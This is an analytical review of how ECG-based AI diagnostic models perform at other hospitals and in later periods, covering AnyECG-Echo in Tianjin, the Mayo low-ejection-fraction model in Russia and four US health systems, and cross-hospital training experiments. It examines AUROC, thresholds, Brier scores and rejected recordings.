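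The drop in performance in Tianjin is hard to explain. Patients there were about four years older on average, and 59% were men, compared with 45% in Beijing. He and colleagues report that performance declines with age, but their main age table doesn't show a steady decline for any of its four conditions. For reduced left ventricular function, the AUROC rises from 0.912 in patients under 50 to 0.961 at ages 65 to 74, then falls to 0.855. The model performed almost equally well in men and women for that condition. The methods section gives no dates for the Tianjin patients, so some of the drop could reflect a different time period as well as a different city.

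A 12-lead version of the model had mean AUROCs of 0.89 in the internal test, 0.84 in the later period and 0.78 in Tianjin. The 11 extra leads therefore added about 0.05, 0.03 and only 0.01, respectively. Some of what the network learned from those leads in Beijing apparently did not carry over. For reduced left ventricular function, He and colleagues compare their single-lead model's internal AUROC of 0.924 favourably with the 0.904 of EchoNext, a 12-lead model trained on far more data, but the single-lead model's AUROC in Tianjin was 0.866.

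### Sixteen thousand patients, eleven cases

The Tianjin test is large, but its AUROC for aortic stenosis has a wide confidence interval, from 0.576 to 0.832, because only 11 patients had the condition. For each of those 11, we can calculate the share of unaffected patients whose model output was lower than theirs. The AUROC is the average of these 11 shares. Thousands of unaffected patients make each share precise, but the average is still imprecise because it includes so few affected patients.

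If the shares have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% margin of error is about 0.14 with eight cases and about 0.01 with 1,478. The reported intervals for mitral stenosis in the internal test and reduced left ventricular function in Tianjin have margins close to these.

For aortic regurgitation, the internal AUROC of 0.928 is based on 17 cases, and its interval (0.841 to 0.979) overlaps the interval for the 27 later cases (0.721 to 0.886), so the decline over time might be mostly chance. The Tianjin result is too low for chance to explain, with 265 cases and an interval of 0.609 to 0.669.

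### Where the enlarged ventricles went

The fall for left ventricular enlargement, from 0.868 to 0.698, may be due to the Tianjin labels rather than a serious failure of the model. Only 26 patients there (0.2%) have the label, compared with 4.5% in Beijing, even though reduced left ventricular function was three times as common in Tianjin.

Another label, global heart enlargement, requires at least three of the heart's four chambers to be enlarged. Tianjin has 289 patients with this label, and each must have at least two enlarged chambers besides the left atrium. The labels for the left ventricle, right atrium and right ventricle should therefore total at least 578, but they total only 166 in the whole Tianjin group. Most likely, doctors there used a single phrase to describe a heart that was enlarged all over, and the rules did not translate it into labels for the separate chambers. Many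 patients with an obviously enlarged left ventricle would then count as not having one.

This could account for most of the fall. Suppose 250 of the 289 belong among the patients with an enlarged left ventricle, and the model ranks them as well for that condition as it does for global enlargement (AUROC 0.877 in Tianjin). Averaging them with the 26 labelled cases gives an AUROC of about 0.86, nearly the same as in Beijing. The real AUROC might be lower, and finding it would require rereading the Tianjin reports. Temporal validation would rarely have this problem, because a department tends to keep using the same wording in its reports.

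### The two conditions that improved

Two AUROCs, those for mitral stenosis and pericardial effusion, were higher in Tianjin than in either Beijing test. The three intervals for mitral stenosis overlap so much that the rise means little, but the Tianjin interval for pericardial effusion (0.790 to 0.870) lies above both Beijing intervals.

A model can do better at a new hospital if the patients there are easier to classify. Tianjin recorded effusions in 0.4% of patients and Beijing in 2.1%. If Tianjin's doctors mentioned only large effusions, the recorded cases would have been easier to see on the ECG. A large effusion weakens the QRS complex, the part of the signal the model relies on most to detect effusions.

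The 12-lead version's results cast doubt on this. Easier cases should have helped both versions, but on the same patients with the same labels, the 12-lead version's AUROC for effusion fell from 0.822 in the internal test to 0.784 in the later period and 0.766 in Tianjin. Its result for mitral stenosis also fell at each step. The gains may therefore be specific to one trained network, and they are poor evidence that the model suits Tianjin's patients better.

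### Were the thresholds fixed?

He and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity for all three tests but do not explain how they set the thresholds. The results for reduced left ventricular function show why it matters:

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 0.924 | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Later patients, Beijing | 0.920 | 89.3% | 76.7% |
| Tianjin | 0.866 | 80.3% | 77.6% |

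The AUROC hardly changed in the later period, but specificity fell by 14 percentage points. Among the 4,384 later patients without the condition, that means about 1,020 false positives instead of 420. If the threshold stayed the same, the model's outputs had risen, and a hospital using it would have sent hundreds more people for unnecessary scans. If the researchers chose a new threshold, the drop reflects that choice and is not evidence of a change over time.

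The other results do not settle whether the thresholds were locked. For left atrial enlargement, the change went the opposite way, with sensitivity falling from 74.0% to 54.3% and specificity rising from 51.0% to 68.3%. If the thresholds were locked, the model's outputs must have drifted up for one condition and down for another. That is possible, but new thresholds would be a simpler explanation.

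Researchers who choose a threshold on the test data often take the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. They can't have done so for aortic stenosis in Tianjin, where sensitivity was 18.2% and specificity 94.0%. The sum is only 12.2 points above the 100% that guessing would achieve. If no threshold did better than that, geometry would limit the AUROC to

$$1-\frac{(1-0.122)^2}{2}\approx 0.61$$

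and the reported AUROC is 0.714. So a better threshold existed, and the researchers did not use it. They may have locked some thresholds, or followed another rule.

Some of the sensitivities also don't match the number of cases. The later test had 13 patients with aortic stenosis, and finding three of them would give a sensitivity of 23.1%. The reported 21.4% matches three out of 14. Perhaps the researchers calculated sensitivity by ECG instead of by patient, since some patients had more than one ECG. The AUROCs are safer for comparing the three tests.

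### Why a lower Brier score can be worse

The study also gives a Brier score for every condition, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities. If the model's output for patient *i* is *f* and the label *y* is 1 or 0, then

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and lower is better. The score reflects both ranking and calibration, which makes it attractive as a single summary. But it depends heavily on prevalence. Imagine a forecast that ignores the ECG and gives every patient the same probability, equal to the prevalence *p*. It is wrong by 1 − *p* for the share *p* who have the condition, and by *p* for everyone else, so its score is

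$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

At a prevalence of 30% this useless forecast scores 0.21, and at 1% it scores 0.0099. A model's Brier score can therefore look much better just because the model is tested at a hospital where the condition is rare. Comparing the model with the constant forecast at each hospital avoids mistaking this for better prediction. The constant forecast's scores below come from the case counts in the study.

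| Condition | Constant, internal | Model, internal | Constant, Tianjin | Model, Tianjin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced left ventricular function | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Left atrial enlargement | 0.216 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.283 |
| Left ventricular enlargement | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.0016 | 0.022 |
| Pericardial effusion | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

For reduced left ventricular function, the model's error score more than tripled in Tianjin, mostly because prevalence rose from 2.7% to 8.9%. The model still beat the constant forecast by about 9%, compared with about 20% in the internal test.

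The scores for left ventricular enlargement give the opposite impression. The model's score improved from 0.038 to 0.022, but a constant forecast that ignores the ECG scores 0.0016 in Tianjin, so the model did about 14 times worse. To score 0.022 with so few labelled cases, the model must have given high probabilities to many patients without the label, for example 0.5 to 1,300 people. This would be expected if many enlarged ventricles are missing from the labels.

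The model's AUROC for pericardial effusion was highest in Tianjin, but its Brier score there was more than twice that of the constant forecast. The model ranked those patients fairly well but gave them poorly calibrated probabilities. For aortic stenosis in Tianjin, the Brier score was 0.001, among the best in the study, but the model found only 18% of cases at the threshold used.

### A later period that was also a pandemic

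The later Beijing patients date from November 2019 to May 2023, almost exactly the years of the COVID-19 pandemic. He and colleagues do not discuss this overlap. The hospital supplied about 307 patients a month to the study before November 2019 and about 105 a month afterwards. People may have avoided the hospital, or been unable to reach it during lockdowns. The study also allowed each patient to belong to only one group, which may have removed returning patients from the later one.

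Either cause could have changed who took the test, but the share of patients with each common condition stayed similar. Reduced left ventricular function rose from 2.7% to 3.1%, and left ventricular enlargement stayed at 4.8%. The AUROCs for the common conditions were also stable, even though these were unusual years. They might have been just as stable in a more ordinary period, but pandemic effects could also have hidden a slow decline by raising the AUROC. The study reports only one figure for the whole period, so readers can't tell which of these happened.

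### Two more ECG models with both tests

*Artificial intelligence-enabled single-lead ECG for non-invasive hyperkalemia detection* (2026) uses the same two hospitals for a model that detects high blood potassium, which can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Its developers trained the model on 10,409 patients in Beijing, then tested it on 5,054 later patients there, excluding anyone in the development set, and on 18,976 patients in Tianjin. The reference standard is a blood test taken, on average, less than half an hour from the ECG. Because this is a laboratory measurement, the labels don't vary with doctors' phrasing, as they do for left ventricular enlargement in AnyECG-Echo.

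Even so, a difference in performance between the cities could come from either the ECG management system or the patients. Beijing used the same system in both periods, while Tianjin used another, and kidney disease was more common among Tianjin's patients than in the development set.

The two tests of an earlier ECG model, in *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals*, were less clear-cut. The developers trained the model on Brazilian ECGs and tested it on 827 more from Brazil, recorded between April and September 2018. Two cardiologists checked the labels for this test and a third settled disagreements, so label quality may have changed along with the date. The test at another site used PTB-XL, the German collection, whose ECGs date from 1989 to 1996, so they came from another country and were also about two decades older than the Brazilian ones.

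Chen and colleagues recommend testing a model first on internal data split by patient, then on later patients, then at another institution, and finally at many centres and in several countries. AnyECG-Echo has been tested in the first three ways. A test at one other hospital cannot show how much results vary between hospitals. The best comparison across hospitals comes from a much simpler model.

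### Ninety hospitals in Ontario

In *Geographic and temporal validity of prediction models* (2016), Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues studied a formula that predicts whether a patient admitted with heart failure will die within a year. It uses 11 facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether they have cancer, but no ECG data. The records came from 90 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, and covered 7,549 patients from 1999–2001 and 7,308 from 2004–2005.

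The formula fitted to the first group had an AUROC of 0.745 when tested on the second, the same as in the internal test, even though only the first group excluded patients with an earlier admission for heart failure. To test the effect of place, Austin and colleagues left out one hospital at a time, fitted the formula to the other 89 and tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC was again about 0.75, but their estimated range for a new hospital was 0.64 to 0.86 in the first period and 0.69 to 0.82 in the second.

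They also separated two ways such a formula can go wrong. The baseline risk can change, so that patients with the same characteristics die more or less often than before, or the predictors can change in strength, such as when low blood pressure is no longer as strongly linked to death. The baseline risk fell. In the later period the odds of death were 11% lower than predicted, which turns a predicted risk of 30% into about 27%. The differences between hospitals were larger. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%, the true risk at a new hospital in the first period could plausibly be from 24% to 38%.

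The predictors' overall strength in the later period was 98% of what it had been, a difference well within the margin of error. Only liver cirrhosis had a clearly different effect in the two periods, and with 11 predictors, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would differ this much by luck. The evidence that predictor strength differed between hospitals was weak. When predictor strength is this stable, recalibrating the formula to the local death rate corrects most of the error. That would not be enough for AnyECG-Echo in Tianjin, where the ranking of patients also got worse.

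The Ontario formula had two advantages over AnyECG-Echo. It was developed with data from 89 hospitals in one province, and Austin and colleagues point out that a model developed at a single centre is more likely to perform poorly elsewhere. It also used variables such as age and blood pressure, which mean much the same thing everywhere, while a raw ECG is affected by the machine that recorded it.

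Even with those advantages, two Ontario hospitals picked at random would typically differ in AUROC by about 0.04 to 0.06, based on the spread that Austin and colleagues estimated. AnyECG-Echo's AUROC for the common conditions fell by about as much between Beijing and Tianjin. If hospitals in China vary as much as those in Ontario, a third hospital could show no loss, or twice the loss seen in Tianjin.

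## The Mayo Clinic model for low ejection fraction in Russia and four US health systems

He and colleagues tested AnyECG-Echo at only one hospital besides its own. Researchers have tested the Mayo Clinic's model for low ejection fraction much more widely, on later patients at Mayo, a random sample of people in two Russian cities, and patients with a parasitic disease in Brazil. A company then retrained it as a commercial product and had that version tested at four US health systems. The results vary a great deal, and they depend more on who was in each test than on how far it was from Mayo.

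### The tests at Mayo

Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, tested the network on 52,870 Mayo patients, with 35% as the cut-off for a low ejection fraction. The AUROC was 0.93. At a threshold of 0.256, the sensitivity was 86.3% and the specificity 85.7%. Most later tests of the model used the same threshold.

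*Prospective validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm* (2019), published a few months later, tested the model on patients from a later period. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) reports that this test included 8,600 patients and that the AUROC was 0.92, almost as high as before.

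*Real-world performance, long-term efficacy, and absence of bias*, by Harmon, Carter and colleagues, is the largest follow-up at Mayo. It covers all 44,986 patients at Mayo's sites in Minnesota, Arizona and Florida who had an ECG in 2019 and an echocardiogram within two weeks of it, excluding anyone whose ECGs had helped to build the model. They changed the definition of a low ejection fraction to 40% or lower, to match newer guidelines. The AUROC was 0.903 overall and above 0.89 in every month, compared with 0.91 for the same cut-off in the original test.

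The AUROC varied much more between groups of patients than between months:

| Mayo patients in 2019 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.903 |
| Outpatients | 0.925 |
| Emergency department | 0.897 |
| Staying in hospital | 0.866 |
| Completely normal ECG | 0.803 |
| Left bundle branch block (a conduction fault) | 0.791 |

The gap of 0.06 between outpatients and inpatients is as large as AnyECG-Echo's gap between Beijing and Tianjin for common conditions. The model also did worse in Mayo's own emergency patients. HealthDay's *AI-Enabled ECG Can Identify Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2020) describes a test by Adedinsewo and colleagues on 1,606 of these patients who came in short of breath. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review by Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, gives the model's AUROC in that test as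 0.89 and its sensitivity as 74%. The model missed about one in four patients with a low ejection fraction, compared with one in seven in the original test.

### A random sample of two Russian cities

The Know Your Heart study collected ECGs and echocardiograms from adults aged 35 to 69 who were chosen at random from the general population of Arkhangelsk and Novosibirsk, whether or not they had symptoms. Attia, Tseng and colleagues ran the 2019 model on 4,277 of them without retraining it. Only 26 people (0.6%) had an ejection fraction of 35% or lower, compared with 7.8% in the original Mayo data.

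The AUROC was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.90). At the threshold of 0.256, the model flagged 118 people, seven of whom had a low ejection fraction. It missed 19 of the 26 people with a low ejection fraction, so sensitivity was 26.9%. Specificity rose to 97.4%.

As with CaMPNet's figure for cardiac arrest, the reported accuracy of 97.0% means little, because calling everyone healthy would have scored 99.4%.

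Attia and colleagues describe the performance as robust. That description is defensible for the AUROC, but hardly for a screening test that missed almost three-quarters of the cases at its original threshold. Yagi, Goto and colleagues (2022) apparently refer to this result in *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence*, where they describe a promising model whose performance "dropped unexpectedly".

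### Why rarity does not explain the missed cases

Low ejection fraction was 13 times rarer in the Russian sample than at Mayo, but this doesn't explain the lower sensitivity there, because sensitivity is calculated only among people who have the condition.

Randomly removing all but 300 of the roughly 4,100 patients with a low ejection fraction from the original Mayo test group would lower prevalence to 0.6%. The remaining 300 would be as ill, on average, as those removed, so the model would still find about 86% of them. Specificity would stay the same because the other 48,700 patients would be unchanged. The AUROC would also stay the same, because the make-up of the groups with and without a low ejection fraction would not change, and only the predictive values would differ.

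The network's only input is the ECG, so its output does not depend on how common low ejection fraction is in Novosibirsk. An identical recording gets the same output there and in Minnesota. If people recorded as having a low ejection fraction got lower outputs in Russia, either their ECGs were different or some of them did not have the condition.

The table applies Mayo's sensitivity and specificity to the Russian sample and compares the result with what happened.

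| | If only prevalence had changed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of 26 | 22 | 7 |
| False positives, of 4,251 | 608 | 111 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.5% | 5.9% |

At Mayo's prevalence of 7.8%, the positive predictive value would be 34%. The lower prevalence in Russia alone would have reduced it to about 3.5%. The observed value was slightly higher because the model flagged so few people without low ejection fraction. The model's outputs were evidently lower in Russia for people with and without the condition, and any explanation has to account for both decreases.

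A model's performance can fall at another site even when prevalence barely differs. In *Left ventricular systolic dysfunction predicted by artificial intelligence using the electrocardiogram*, Brito, Attia and colleagues (2021) ran the Mayo model on 1,304 people in Brazil with Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. Of these, 93 (7.1%) had an ejection fraction of 40% or lower, about the same proportion as at Mayo. The AUROC was 0.839, well below Mayo's 0.91 for that cut-off.

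### Weighing the other explanations

Attia and colleagues suggest that the Russian cases were milder. I find no direct measurement of this in their results, but the circumstances fit.

Mayo's patients had echocardiograms because a doctor ordered them. In the 2019 follow-up, 96% of those with a low ejection fraction and 35% of those without had heart failure on their records. In the Russian sample, 14% of people reported heart failure. A random sample will include people with weak hearts who have never felt ill, and its members without a low ejection fraction will be healthier than people sent for an echocardiogram. That would lower the model's outputs in both groups.

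Mayo's results for patients with completely normal ECGs support this explanation. At the same threshold, Harmon and colleagues found a sensitivity of 19.4%, a specificity of 99.1% and an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 26.9%, 97.4% and 0.82 in Russia. The comparison isn't exact, because Harmon and colleagues used the 40% cut-off and selected patients by how their ECGs looked, which makes a low sensitivity less surprising. But it shows that performance can drop this much even at Mayo.

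Errors in the echocardiograms are another possible explanation. The Russian study measured ejection fraction in two ways that agreed poorly (one explained only 30% of the variation in the other), and Attia and colleagues kept the method that cardiologists generally trust more. Low ejection fraction was so rare in this study that even a tiny error rate could produce a large share of the cases. If the scans wrongly showed it in 3 of every 1,000 healthy people, about 13 of the 26 recorded cases would be healthy people.

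Wrong labels may have contributed, but they can't explain both the AUROC of 0.82 and the sensitivity of 27%. If the model performs on real cases as it did at Mayo, and people with wrong labels get outputs like those of other healthy people, about a quarter of the 26 labels would have to be wrong to lower the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.82. Sensitivity would then be about 65%, far above the observed 27%. Lowering sensitivity to 27% would take about 18 or 19 wrong labels, but the AUROC would then be near 0.63, below the confidence interval. Wrong labels also don't explain why the model flagged so few healthy people.

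The Russian study also used different ECG machines, made in Hungary, and the researchers filtered the recordings again before giving them to the model. Either a changed signal or healthier hearts could lower the model's output for everyone. Attia and colleagues report that varying the recording length and the method of measuring ejection fraction made little difference. Those checks don't test the filtering, but recording the same people on both kinds of machine would.

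Chance cannot plausibly explain the fall in sensitivity. If the true sensitivity were 86.3%, the model should have found 22 or 23 of the 26 cases, and finding only seven would be practically impossible. The confidence interval runs from 11.6% to 47.8%. The small number of cases does make it hard to find the cause of the fall. Each case changes the sensitivity by almost four percentage points, so splitting the 26 by sex, age or severity leaves groups too small to compare.

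### Lowering the threshold

Attia and colleagues also tried lower thresholds on the Russian data. The last column below shows how many people would need an echocardiogram to find one case.

| Threshold | People flagged | Cases found, of 26 | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Scans per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.256 | 118 (3%) | 7 | 97.4% | 5.9% | 17 |
| 0.0239 | 1,131 (26%) | 19 | 73.8% | 1.7% | 60 |
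| 0.0180 | 1,413 (33%) | 21 | 67.3% | 1.5% | 67 |
| 0.0163 | 1,543 (36%) | 22 | 64.2% | 1.4% | 70 |
| 0.0127 | 1,866 (44%) | 24 | 56.7% | 1.3% | 78 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.256 to 0.0163 raises sensitivity from 26.9% to 84.6%. At the lower threshold, 15 more people with low ejection fraction are found and 1,425 more people are sent for scans, or 95 scans for each extra case. Scanning all 4,277 people without any model would take 165 scans per case. The model still reduces the number of scans at the lower threshold, but by far less than a health service would expect from its Mayo results.

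A new threshold doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so the AUROC is 0.82 in every row of the table. No row comes close to the combination of 86% sensitivity and 86% specificity that the model had at Mayo.

The threshold of 0.0163 is also uncertain. Attia and colleagues chose it because it gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in these same 4,277 people, which tends to overstate how well a threshold performs. When they repeated the choice on random resamples of the data, the 95% interval for the best threshold ran from 0.013 to 0.040. The observed sensitivity of 22 out of 26 is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 65% to 96%, even before allowing for how they chose the threshold.

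In the Brazilian study the best threshold was 0.40, about 25 times the Russian one. Researchers had recruited the Brazilian patients partly because an earlier ECG was abnormal, and most had major ECG abnormalities, so the model often produced high outputs even for people with normal ejection fractions. At 0.40 it had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 83%. In the Russian sample, this threshold would miss at least as many people with low ejection fractions as 0.256 did.

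Attia and colleagues conclude that different populations may need different thresholds, and that low-prevalence populations may need lower ones. The first conclusion is right, but the second needs care because low prevalence alone gives no reason for sensitivity to fall, as the Mayo thought experiment shows. The right threshold depends on how the model's outputs are distributed among sick and healthy people locally. Measuring this requires cases, and at a prevalence of 0.6%, collecting even 100 of them would take ECGs and scans from more than 16,000 people.

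The same caution applies to a table in their paper that shows how the positive predictive value would rise with prevalence. The table holds sensitivity at 84.6% and specificity at 64.2%, and gives a value of 17% at a prevalence of 8%. The arithmetic is correct, but the original results at Mayo, where prevalence was about 8%, imply a value of 34%, because the patients there differed in more than how many had a low ejection fraction.

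### A retrained product at four US health systems

The next big test used a version of the 2019 model rebuilt by Anumana, a company that licensed Mayo's technology. Anumana had used different software and a similar network, and had retrained the model to detect an ejection fraction of 40% or lower. Its product also cleans the ECG signal and checks its quality before making a prediction. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2023) released a summary when it cleared the product for sale. According to that summary, development used data from 93,722 Mayo patients. In the 30% set aside for testing, sensitivity was 85.7% and specificity was 84.2%.

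*Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) then tested the locked product at health systems in Boston, New York, South Dakota and Utah. Each system supplied data on 4,000 patients who had an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days of each other. After quality checks, 13,960 patients remained, and 1,096 of them (7.9%) had a low ejection fraction.

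At the four US health systems, which supplied no training data, the AUROC was 0.919, sensitivity was 84.5% and specificity was 83.6%. The plan required the lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity to exceed 80%, and they were 82.2% and 82.9%. Sensitivity was about one percentage point lower than in the product's internal test, and specificity fell by less.

The model, the cut-off, the patients and the signal handling all changed between the Russian and US tests, so the US result doesn't show that retraining fixed whatever went wrong in Russia. The US patients resembled Mayo's: doctors had ordered scans for them, a quarter had a history of heart failure, and the prevalence of low ejection fraction was almost the same as in the original study. Running the retrained product on the Russian recordings would separate the effect of the model from that of the other changes.

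In the US, the product flagged 92% of patients with an ejection fraction of 30% or lower (503 of 545). The reported totals imply that it flagged about 77% of those between 30% and 40%, about half of those between 40% and 50%, and 14% of those at 50% or above. It therefore flagged most of the milder US cases. If the 2019 model behaves similarly, ejection fractions just below the cut-off can't by themselves explain a sensitivity of 27% in Russia. Mild disease could explain it only if the Russian cases had few of the ECG changes that usually accompany a weak heart.

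Carter and colleagues report that sensitivity and specificity both exceeded 80% at every site, with no significant difference between sites (*P* = 0.45). Their test for differences compares odds ratios:

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}}\times\frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

The test compares odds ratios, so it can miss a shift in the model's outputs that raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or the reverse. For example, a site with 87% sensitivity and 81% specificity has the same odds ratio as a site with 81% sensitivity and 87% specificity. The New York site also had only 151 cases, so the margin of error for its sensitivity is about six points. Large differences between the four sites are unlikely, but moderate ones could have gone undetected.

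The positive predictive value was 30.5% among these patients. The product is also meant for primary care, where low ejection fraction may be less common. At a prevalence of 2%, the positive predictive value would be about 10%.

### When the software gives no answer

The product rejected 2,040 of the 16,000 records the sites supplied, or nearly 13%, leaving 13,960 patients. In 1,719 of the rejected records, the ECG machine's low-pass filter, which removes fast changes from the signal, had a setting the software could not accept. Rejections were uneven across sites, as can be seen by subtracting the patients analysed at each site from the 4,000 supplied.

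| Health system | Rejected, of 4,000 | Analysed | With low ejection fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 32 (0.8%) | 3,968 | 383 (9.7%) |
| Montefiore, New York | 1,283 (32.1%) | 2,717 | 151 (5.6%) |
| Monument Health, South Dakota | 127 (3.2%) | 3,873 | 320 (8.3%) |
| University of Utah | 598 (15.0%) | 3,402 | 242 (7.1%) |

Only 321 records in the whole study failed for other reasons, so the filter setting must account for at least 962 of Montefiore's rejections. Montefiore also supplied more than half of the Black and Hispanic patients in the final analysis. If its rejected patients had a similar racial and ethnic makeup, the study lost several hundred people from each group. The study's finding that the model performed similarly across racial groups applies to patients whose ECGs the software accepted.

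When Carter and colleagues counted every rejected record as an error, sensitivity fell to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. Based on those figures, about 114 of the 2,040 rejected patients had a low ejection fraction. They all count as missed here, and the other 1,926 or so count as false alarms.

No hospital would get both kinds of error at once, though. When the product rejects an ECG, it returns "Error", so staff can't tell which patients with rejected ECGs have weak hearts. They might send all of these patients for scans, or none. The last two rows of this table show the results each policy would give.

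| Treatment of rejected ECGs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| All counted as errors | 76.5% | 72.7% |
| No patient gets a scan | 76.5% | 85.7% |
| Every patient gets a scan | 86.0% | 72.7% |

The sensitivity a hospital would see therefore lies between the published worst case and the figure that leaves out rejected ECGs. The average also hides differences between sites. Suppose Montefiore's sensitivity on accepted ECGs was 84.5%, weak hearts were as common among its rejected patients as among its accepted ones, and the rejected patients got no scan. The product would then find only about 57% of Montefiore's cases, compared with 84% in Boston. A hospital could presumably change the filter setting for new ECGs, but it would have to know about the problem first.

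Reviews differ in whether they mention the rejected ECGs. Bollmann and colleagues list them, along with the 76.5% sensitivity, as caveats of the study. Barboza, Ramirez-Teran and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, count the study as 13,960 patients. Their pooled sensitivity of 86% for weak hearts, from five studies, therefore applies to ECGs that the software could read.

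### Patients and machines outside the US test

Carter and colleagues also excluded paced ECGs, in which a pacemaker triggers the heartbeat, because the training data had none. The FDA's clearance excludes them too. Weak hearts can be common among patients with pacemakers. In the Brazilian study, 22 of the 92 patients with a low ejection fraction had one. Chagas disease often damages the heart's conduction, so the share would probably be lower elsewhere.

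The reference standard was also stricter than ordinary practice. Carter and colleagues accepted only ejection fractions measured by one standard method, at sites whose procedures had passed a review. The registration entry, Montefiore Einstein's *A Multi-Center Study of Detection of Low Ventricular Ejection Fraction*, also excludes technically difficult echocardiograms. These choices make the labels more reliable, but they may also make the results look better than they would against everyday measurements. In Mayo's 2019 follow-up, the AUROC was only 0.743 for the 133 patients whose ejection fraction a doctor had estimated by eye.

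The paper is inconsistent about the ECG machines. It lists Boston, Montefiore and Utah as using General Electric equipment, then says that Montefiore used Philips, and gives no manufacturer for South Dakota. One of the two mentions of Montefiore is presumably a mistake for Monument, the South Dakota system, but the text doesn't show which. This matters because Montefiore had by far the most rejections. However, the manufacturer alone can't explain the differences in rejection rates, because Boston and Utah are listed only as General Electric sites and their rates were 0.8% and 15%.

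Anumana paid for the study and employs four of its authors, and Mayo and several other authors could profit from the product. Only Mayo had access to the data, and the company took no part in the analysis. The Russian study had public and charitable funding, but some of its authors also had a financial interest in the model. The model's developers therefore took part in both tests. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, and the Russian paper reported its low sensitivity plainly, but outsiders seldom get to run such tests themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram Models for Detection of Left Ventricular Dysfunction*, Croon, Boonstra and colleagues found 51 published models for detecting weak hearts and invited their developers to share them, but only four groups did.

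In July 2025, after the US test, the FDA (2025) cleared a new version of the product for two more Philips models, based on software and labelling checks rather than a new patient study. It also approved a plan for future updates, which lets Anumana release a new version if, on a set of records that includes at least 20% new data, sensitivity and specificity are at least as high as the old version's and one of them is higher. Up to 80% of the records can therefore be ones already used to test earlier versions. If the company tries several candidates on those records and keeps the best, part of the improvement may be luck with those patients, and how much can be measured only on the new records.

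## Experiments that train at some hospitals and test at others

The Mayo tests used one model in different places, so the new patients, the new machines or the model's training could each explain a low score. Researchers can narrow down the cause by training the same network separately at several hospitals and testing every version on the same patients. Yagi and colleagues did this at four hospitals: Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General in Boston, the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), and Keio University Hospital in Tokyo.

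### One network, trained in Boston and in Tokyo

Each hospital supplied ECGs recorded within 14 days of an echocardiogram, and each network was trained to detect an ejection fraction below 40%. The researchers used half of each hospital's data for training, a fifth for choosing the best version of the network, and the rest for the internal test, with no patient in more than one part. They then tested each network on all the data from the other three hospitals, using one ECG per patient.

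| Tested at | AUROC, Brigham model | AUROC, Keio model |
|---|---|---|
| Brigham | 0.913 (internal) | 0.856 |
| Massachusetts General | 0.905 | 0.849 |
| UCSF | 0.910 | 0.877 |
| Keio | 0.915 | 0.914 (internal) |

The two models performed equally well in internal tests. At other hospitals, the Brigham model maintained its AUROC, while the Keio model's AUROC fell by 0.037 to 0.065.

Yagi and colleagues set the thresholds so that the Brigham and Keio models each found 80% of the weak hearts at each new hospital. At Massachusetts General, the positive predictive value was 41% for the Brigham model and 27% for the Keio model. At UCSF, it was 33% and 26%. So for every 80 cases found at Massachusetts General, the Brigham model would raise about 115 false alarms and the Keio model about 216. Because the researchers chose these thresholds using the new hospitals' data, the comparison doesn't show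 how either model would do with a threshold locked beforehand.

Both models were tested on the same patients and labels at Massachusetts General and UCSF, so difficult cases there can't by themselves explain the gap between the models' results. The models must have learned different things in training.

The Brigham supplied 75,033 ECGs and Keio 30,836. Half of each set was used for training, so the Brigham network learned from roughly 37,500 ECGs and the Keio network from roughly 15,400. A smaller training set could explain the Keio model's losses at other hospitals, but it would normally lower the internal score too. Perhaps the Keio network kept its internal score up by learning patterns that only worked in Tokyo. UCSF supplied 36,314 ECGs, not many more than Keio, so its model would help show whether training set size explains the losses, but the paper's text gives AUROCs only for the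 Brigham and Keio models.

Yagi and colleagues suggest that ECG machines from different makers process the signal differently. They couldn't test this because no hospital had machines from several makers. A simple mismatch between machines should also have lowered the Brigham model's AUROC in Tokyo, but it was as high there as at the Brigham. A loss could still be hidden if Keio's patients were easier to classify. The one-way loss fits better with the Brigham having more training data, or more varied data. Retraining the Brigham network on a random 15,400 of its ECGs would show how much of the gap comes from the amount of training data alone.

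### The published model in Leipzig

The Boston group put a model online for anyone to use. An unrelated team, König, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), tested it in *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms* on 42,291 ECGs from 31,944 patients of the Heart Center Leipzig and found an AUROC of 0.88.

König and colleagues call the AUROC of 0.88 comparable to the original results, but their methods section doesn't identify which of the four models the website runs. An AUROC of 0.88 would be a drop of about 0.03 for the Brigham model but slightly better than the Keio model's results in the United States. König and colleagues also tried removing slow drift and extreme voltages from 3,185 of the ECGs, but the AUROC was 0.89 with or without this step.

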